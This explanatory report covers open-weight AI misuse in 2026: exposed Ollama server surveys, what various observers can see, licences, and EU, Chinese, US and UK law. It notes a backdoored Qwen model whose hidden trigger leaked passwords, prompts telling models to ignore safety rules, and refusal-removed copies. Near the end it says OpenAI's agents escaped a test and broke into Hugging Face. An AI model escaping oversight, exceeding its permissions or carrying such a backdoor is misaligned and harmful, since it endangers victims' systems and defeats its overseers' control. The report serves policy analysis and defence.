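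That company may not be checking for misuse, however. RUSI reviewed the public documentation of five large hosts of open-weight models and found that none described a compulsory filter on every prompt and answer. The hacker in the Telegram case sent requests straight to DeepSeek's own API, and Unit 42 reports no action by DeepSeek. By contrast, OpenAI had already disabled an account that it believed belonged to the same campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. If hosts of open-weight models began to monitor use as closely as OpenAI, some attackers would probably move to private hardware, where their activity would go unrecorded.

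### What surveys of exposed servers count

Researchers can also look for self-hosted models directly. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a survey conducted with Censys, a company that scans the internet. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but its owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. The researchers scanned for exposed Ollama servers for 293 days and queried each for its models and their capabilities. They made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different servers in 130 countries.

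The number visible at any one time was much smaller. The scans averaged about 24,700 observations a day, so they can't have found more than that many different servers on an average day. More than a third of the servers appeared only once, while about 23,000 produced three-quarters of the observations. Some of the one-time servers may be home machines that were counted more than once because their internet addresses changed. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an undated survey, found only 10,600 servers. More than a quarter of them weren't on Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel a program listens on), so a scan of only that port would have missed them.

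Over 48% of the servers in the larger survey advertised tool use. This is better evidence of how many servers could power an agent than of how many do, because a model's request for a tool does nothing without a scaffold, and the scan can't detect whether one is connected. SentinelLABS therefore goes too far in treating advertised tool use as a sign that the servers can run code and act on other systems.

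Most of the servers are also unlikely to power a strong agent. The most common model size was 8–14 billion parameters, smaller than any model in TrustedSec's final test, and the three most common families (Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2) are old by late-2026 standards.

SentinelLABS found 201 servers, about 0.1%, with a standard prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. It calls this a minimum because it could read only some of the prompts. A model whose refusals have been removed doesn't need such a prompt, so the number of servers with weakened safeguards is probably much higher. But a server without safeguards may belong to a novelist or a security researcher, and the survey doesn't show what people used the servers for.

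The survey also misses the most relevant users, because it doesn't detect criminals who keep Ollama's default setting or anyone who uses a different inference program. Exposed servers also matter to misuse because strangers can send them requests for free. The owner then pays for the electricity, and an investigation may lead to the owner's address instead of the attacker's.

### Who can still see something?

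When a model runs privately, no one outside sees the prompts. Several parties can still see something else:

| Who | What they can see | When | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's network defenders | Logins, traffic and changes on their own systems | During the attack if they are watching, otherwise afterwards | Which model it was and where it ran |
| A cloud company renting out the server | The customer's account, payments, processor use and network traffic | From the start of the rental, though it may look only after a complaint | Prompts and answers |
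| A model download site | Which address or account downloaded which file | Before any misuse | The purpose, and copies from elsewhere |
| Investigators with a seized machine | The model, the scaffold and any saved history | After they have identified a suspect | Whatever the user deleted or encrypted |

Network defenders have the best chance of stopping an attack while it is under way. At one of the universities in Amazon's case, the agents spent about 16 hours on a single server without success. They then tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations over six hours. Anyone monitoring those systems had most of a day to notice. The agents could write files to the server within about 11 minutes of finding the flaw in the medical imaging program.

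A victim can detect an attack without being able to tell which model was behind it. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company couldn't say which model they used, or even whether it was open-weight. Vectra AI notes that the answer emerged only because OpenAI came forward. If an attacker hosts the model, only the attacker could come forward. An incident report may therefore omit the model because the victim couldn't identify it, rather than through carelessness.

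A cloud company sees less if the attacker runs the scaffold with one company and the model with another. The first can see traffic going to the victim, while the second sees a busy processor and a stream of text that is usually encrypted. Unit 42 traced the Cairn espionage to a server in Hong Kong, but the scaffold's location doesn't reveal where GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek was running.

Download sites encounter users earliest but have the least information about them. A model like gpt-oss-120b is so popular that downloading it is no sign of bad intent. Downloading a refusal-removed copy is slightly more suspicious, but researchers and hobbyists use those too. Sites can more usefully track which models are available, such as when a new refusal-removed copy of a strong model appears and how quickly it spreads.

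Investigators who seize a machine can learn the most, but only from what the scaffold saved, because the model's weights are the same as every other copy unless the user has retrained it. Unit 42's accidental view of the hacker's workspace gives an idea of what a seizure might produce. The workspace held target lists, a history of typed commands, and logs of the agent's sessions. Unit 42's research director told IT Brew that the session logs let the team read the hacker's instructions. But the hacker had emptied some folders, and no chat logs from Codex remained. Police also need grounds to seize a machine, and RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply.

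These observers are most useful for detecting cyberattacks, which have to reach someone else's computer. A fraudster's messages also reach other people, who may report them. Someone who asks a self-hosted model for help planning a terrorist attack or growing a pathogen may leave no trace outside the machine until they buy materials or talk to someone. The absence of known cases is therefore even weaker evidence against misuse in those fields than in hacking.

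### What Microsoft and NVIDIA ask of organisations

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance warns that these organisations may have to provide the safety controls and monitoring that a closed model's provider would otherwise handle. It recommends controls that they can update quickly, such as input and output filters, limits on access and request numbers, and human oversight, because retraining the model may be too slow to keep up with new threats.

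The guidance also tells organisations to confirm that they have the developer's original file before testing the model's behaviour, because someone may have altered the copy. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this risk by hiding a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When the company ran the model in Codex CLI, a hidden trigger made it hand over a project's passwords. An organisation could run many ordinary tests without setting off the trigger.

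This is sound advice for an honest organisation, and it would make some misuse visible. A company that logs requests could catch an employee using its model to write fraudulent emails, and one that restricts access wouldn't be among the exposed servers in SentinelLABS's survey. But these controls depend on the person who runs the machine, so an attacker who runs their own can delete the logs, and nobody else receives an alert.

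## Who can restrict the release or use of open weights?

A developer can withhold a model's weights, but nobody can recall them once they are public. Download sites, cloud companies and governments can still make misuse slower or riskier for some people, but they can't reliably stop someone who already has the weights and a machine that can run them.

### What the developer can do

The simplest restriction is to delay the release. Z.ai promised to publish GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model, so that security partners could use it first, but it published them three days early, on 25 August. According to noze, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of the smaller Flash version by 2 September, though some are probably repeat downloads. Kumari adds that several developers released modified versions within days.

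A developer can also give the weights only to approved applicants. Hugging Face has a feature for this, and a demonstration page on the site, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, uses it to recreate an application form for security partners, with manual review of each request. The weakness is that every approved applicant gets a complete copy. If each of n applicants independently has a probability q of leaking it, the probability of at least one leak is:

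1 − (1 − q)^n

If each approved applicant independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 approved applicants and 63% with 1,000. Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were on public file-sharing networks within about a week.

Licences set conditions for people who already have the weights. GLM-5.2 came with the standard MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3 has a custom licence with an extra clause, quoted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Under the clause, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months, including its affiliates' revenue, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. According to noze, the clause exempts products that build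 the model into specific features and services that only pass requests to another host. Flash has the standard MIT licence.

Other Chinese developers have tightened their terms. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that offer the model as a service to have a commercial agreement, and MiniMax M3's licence prohibits certain uses.

Licences work through the threat of legal action, so they mainly bind companies that can be found and sued and have a reputation to protect. They are unlikely to deter someone who is already breaking into computers. But hosts have reason to comply, and most misuse of the largest open-weight models probably passes through a host. A licence could require every host to filter requests and check its customers. Z.ai's clause is much narrower, because it applies only to the largest companies and doesn't specify what they have to do.

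### Download sites and cloud hosts

A download site can delete a file or require approval to download it. This keeps the model from some casual users, but it also keeps researchers from getting copies modified to remove refusals, which they study. People can still move the file to another site or share it directly. Removal also tends to come late. For example, GLM-5.3 and Flash together had more than half a million downloads in just over a week.

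Sites would also struggle to find altered models. They can search for labels such as "abliterated", but an uploader can choose another name, and an altered copy looks much like any other customised model until someone runs it. Testing every upload with harmful requests would be expensive for models that need a whole server to run.

A cloud company can check a customer's identity, refuse to rent them a server, or shut the server down after a complaint. These controls matter most for models that few people can run at home. They don't restrict models that fit on a gaming graphics card, and an attacker can get around them by using a stolen identity or a less careful company abroad.

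Cloud companies can't pick out attackers by how much computing they use, because running a model takes far less than training one. Processing a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses. For Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token, a job of 100 million tokens therefore takes:

2 × 104 billion × 100 million ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations

An attacker could use only about one five-millionth of the 10^26 operations that some laws use to identify the largest training runs. Identity checks strict enough to catch such an attacker would have to cover almost everyone who rents an AI server, including many small companies with ordinary uses.

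### Which models do the laws cover?

The EU, California and China all use training compute to decide which models need extra attention.

| | Threshold | What the developer has to do | Could it stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Yes, the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
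| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | No |
| China's draft export rules | At least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten | Get an export licence | Yes, but the licence for an open release would be automatic |

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model like Kimi K3 would therefore cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and California's after about 160 trillion. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs behind released Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 operations. This is above the EU threshold but a fifth of California's, so SB 53 did not cover any Chinese model released by October 2026.

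China's parameter test would cover large mixture-of-experts models that fall below its compute threshold. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter limit, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But size is a poor guide to misuse. GLM-5.3, which CAISI ranked as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September, has fewer than a trillion parameters. The Chinese rules would cover it only through the top-ten test, which doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

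### How the EU AI Act treats open weights

The AI Act does not prohibit anyone from publishing weights. It places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and partly exempts providers that use a free and open-source licence. An exempt provider doesn't have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

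The Commission's 2025 guidelines don't count a licence as free and open-source if it restricts use according to the user's size. Z.ai's $10 billion clause may therefore disqualify GLM-5.3 from the exemption, while Flash's MIT licence would qualify.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider then has to run adversarial tests on the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The exemption stops there because it covers only transparency duties. Publishing the weights provides some transparency, but it does not make a dangerous model safer. The Act's preamble acknowledges that compliance may be harder to ensure after an open release.

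The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a recall, but a recall would only remove the weights from the developer's pages and from hosts that cooperate. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but a company with no office, assets or paying customers there has little to lose by ignoring a fine.

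People who modify a model mostly don't take on the provider's duties. Under the guidelines, someone normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Anthropic reportedly needed about 2,200 processor-hours to remove refusals in its GLM-5.3 tests. On a processor that performs 10^15 operations a second, that is at most 8 × 10^21 operations, about 1/400 of the threshold. Someone who uploads a copy with refusals removed would therefore probably owe no tests or reports, even if they were identified.

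CFG, a European think tank, warns in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that applying ordinary open-source policy to open-weight AI models could undermine the specialised rules they need.

### China's export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the national list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the ban would cover certain systems that generate malicious code and adapt it to avoid detection. Exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities would require a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December.

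Since the day of the announcement, however, companies have had to register before exporting a listed technology, for instance by licensing it to users abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration gives Beijing a record of releases, but it hasn't stopped the largest ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, although its 2.8 trillion parameters put it above the size threshold.

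The final rules may not stop open-weight releases either. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that companies could export open-source technology as soon as they register it. That would leave no time for a misuse test. ChinaTalk points out that the public-domain exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

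China's commerce ministry says it wants to keep these technologies from non-state attackers, but ChinaTalk considers the controls on frontier models mainly a way to protect Chinese intellectual property. Beijing could turn the controls into a real restriction on open weights by making the licences discretionary.

### What the US government has tried

In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to a University of Surrey press release. The government lifted the controls on 1 July. A state can quickly shut off a hosted model this way, but the same order would not have disabled downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

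American export law generally doesn't cover published technology. A January 2025 rule controlled the weights of the largest closed models but exempted openly published ones, and the government withdrew it that May.

In July 2026 officials turned to the Chinese developers instead. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to a listed foreign company. A listing could make Moonshot's next model harder to train, but wouldn't remove the weights of its earlier ones. In November, Hugging Face, an American company, was still offering new Moonshot weights.

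### Criminal law and the British questions

Criminal law applies to an attack whichever model the attacker used. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to break into a computer, or to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for a break-in. The supply offence could in principle apply to a person who advertises a model with its refusals removed to hackers. It would be much harder to use against someone who posts the same file for general use, because prosecutors would have to prove what that person believed.

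RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models, and to have guidance, working relationships and police capabilities in place before criminals use these models routinely. Many of these powers work through companies. Police can ask the developer of a closed model for a suspect's records, but with a self-hosted model they would have to seize the machine or get a warrant to hack into it.

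A rented server falls between these cases. Guidance would have to settle, for example, whether the cloud company counts as a telecommunications operator under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and what the company must provide, since it doesn't normally keep its customers' prompts. Any new duty to record those prompts would also affect every lawful customer.

### The letter of July 2026 and the replies

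Kimi K3's success led to reports that American officials were considering limits on Chinese models. The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories within three days (PPC Land, 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not.

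The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition mainly because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also argue that outsiders can find and correct faults in open models, while closed models can fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. On economic grounds, they argue that open weights let universities and small businesses use advanced AI without paying frontier-model prices or depending on one supplier.

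Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He agrees about access, competition and control, and says Anthropic has never called for a ban on open weights. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the people likely to misuse them. But he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences would take years to build. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, and says China would have to take part.

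Amodei doesn't specify what should happen to an open-weight model that fails such a test. If its developer is forbidden to publish it, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on some open weights, and he and the signatories probably disagree most about this. The signatories also support testing, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works better for a product that can be recalled than for weights, because copies of the weights will have spread by the time someone demonstrates the harm.

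Companies on both sides of the debate over restricting open weights have a commercial interest. Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that restricted access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

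OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that an open-weight model due at the end of the month would probably make the threat grow significantly faster. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that his post linked to GLM-5.3. Brockman was advising security teams to prepare, which doesn't contradict OpenAI's signature on the letter. Public cases haven't confirmed his warning yet. The espionage campaign that provides the best evidence of harm by open-weight agents used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.

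The argument continued in November, when Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quoted an Anthropic executive, Guillaume Princen, as saying that open weights carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert, of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, replied that visible vulnerabilities are also easier to fix. That is a good argument for an honest company that installs the corrected version, but a fix doesn't stop an attacker who prefers the old one.

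### What the Hugging Face case shows

The strongest practical example of open weights helping defenders is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). After the July break-in, the company wanted AI agents to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This required submitting the attackers' actual commands and code, but the safeguards on hosted models blocked them. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the credentials in the logs left its systems.

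This is good evidence that filters can obstruct legitimate defence during an emergency, but weaker evidence that every open-weight model should remain available. The developer of a closed model could have approved Hugging Face in advance for a less restricted version, although the logs would still have gone to another company. Analysing a log also doesn't require the ability to build new exploits, so a model with weaker offensive skills might have been enough.

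Hugging Face says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a capable model they can run themselves. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, told Fortune that open source is the fastest way to give defenders the capabilities that attackers have. His company's business is built on open models, but the problem he describes was real.

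The break-in also supports the signatories' point that closed models aren't automatically safe. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had turned off their safeguards.

### What defenders can do in four to seven months

AISI proposes that defenders with early access to the best closed models use the lag of four to seven months to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak already give selected organisations such access. For GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good as Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, the window was at the short end of that range. Trusted organisations had Mythos Preview from April, and anyone could download GLM-5.3 from 25 August.

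Finding a flaw uses up only part of the window. The software's maintainers then have to write and test a correction, and users have to install it:

time left for finding flaws = window − time to fix − time to install

Security researchers commonly give a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If the fix takes that long and installation takes another month, defenders have no time to search for flaws in a four-month window, and about three months in a seven-month window. Urgent fixes can be much faster, so defenders gain most by starting with the flaws that would do the most damage.

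Maintainers can also take a long time to fix a large number of flaws. Uren reports that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July, and that AI tools probably found them, though nobody had confirmed this. As a hypothetical example, if defenders report 10,000 flaws and maintainers can fix 40 a day, the work takes 250 days. AI can help write the fixes, but maintainers still have to check that the fixes don't break anything.

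The window therefore works best for widely used software that updates automatically, such as browsers. It is too short for much hospital and factory equipment, which may go years without an update, and no window helps with products that nobody maintains. It also does little about weak passwords and old flaws. The agents in the espionage campaign mostly used familiar weaknesses, many of which the victims could have fixed without a frontier model. A published fix can also point attackers to a flaw that remains on machines without the update.

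Most organisations don't get early access. Kumari notes that some of the American models in CAISI's comparison were open only to vetted users, while anyone could download GLM-5.3. A company outside the access programmes benefits from fixes made by others, but it may not be able to search its own code with an equally capable model until attackers have one too. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that access decisions made on national-security grounds can exclude legitimate users. Admitting more defenders reduces that problem but raises the chance that one of them will misuse the access.

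Release controls can lengthen the window. Z.ai's 11-day delay adds about 9% to a four-month window, and a two-month test before publication would add 50%. The extra time is a practical reason to require testing even for models that pass, though the work starts again with each stronger closed model.

The proposal helps much less against other kinds of misuse. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but there is no comparably fast way to protect people from fraud. In biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years, four to seven months might be enough to plan a response and order supplies, but not to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine.
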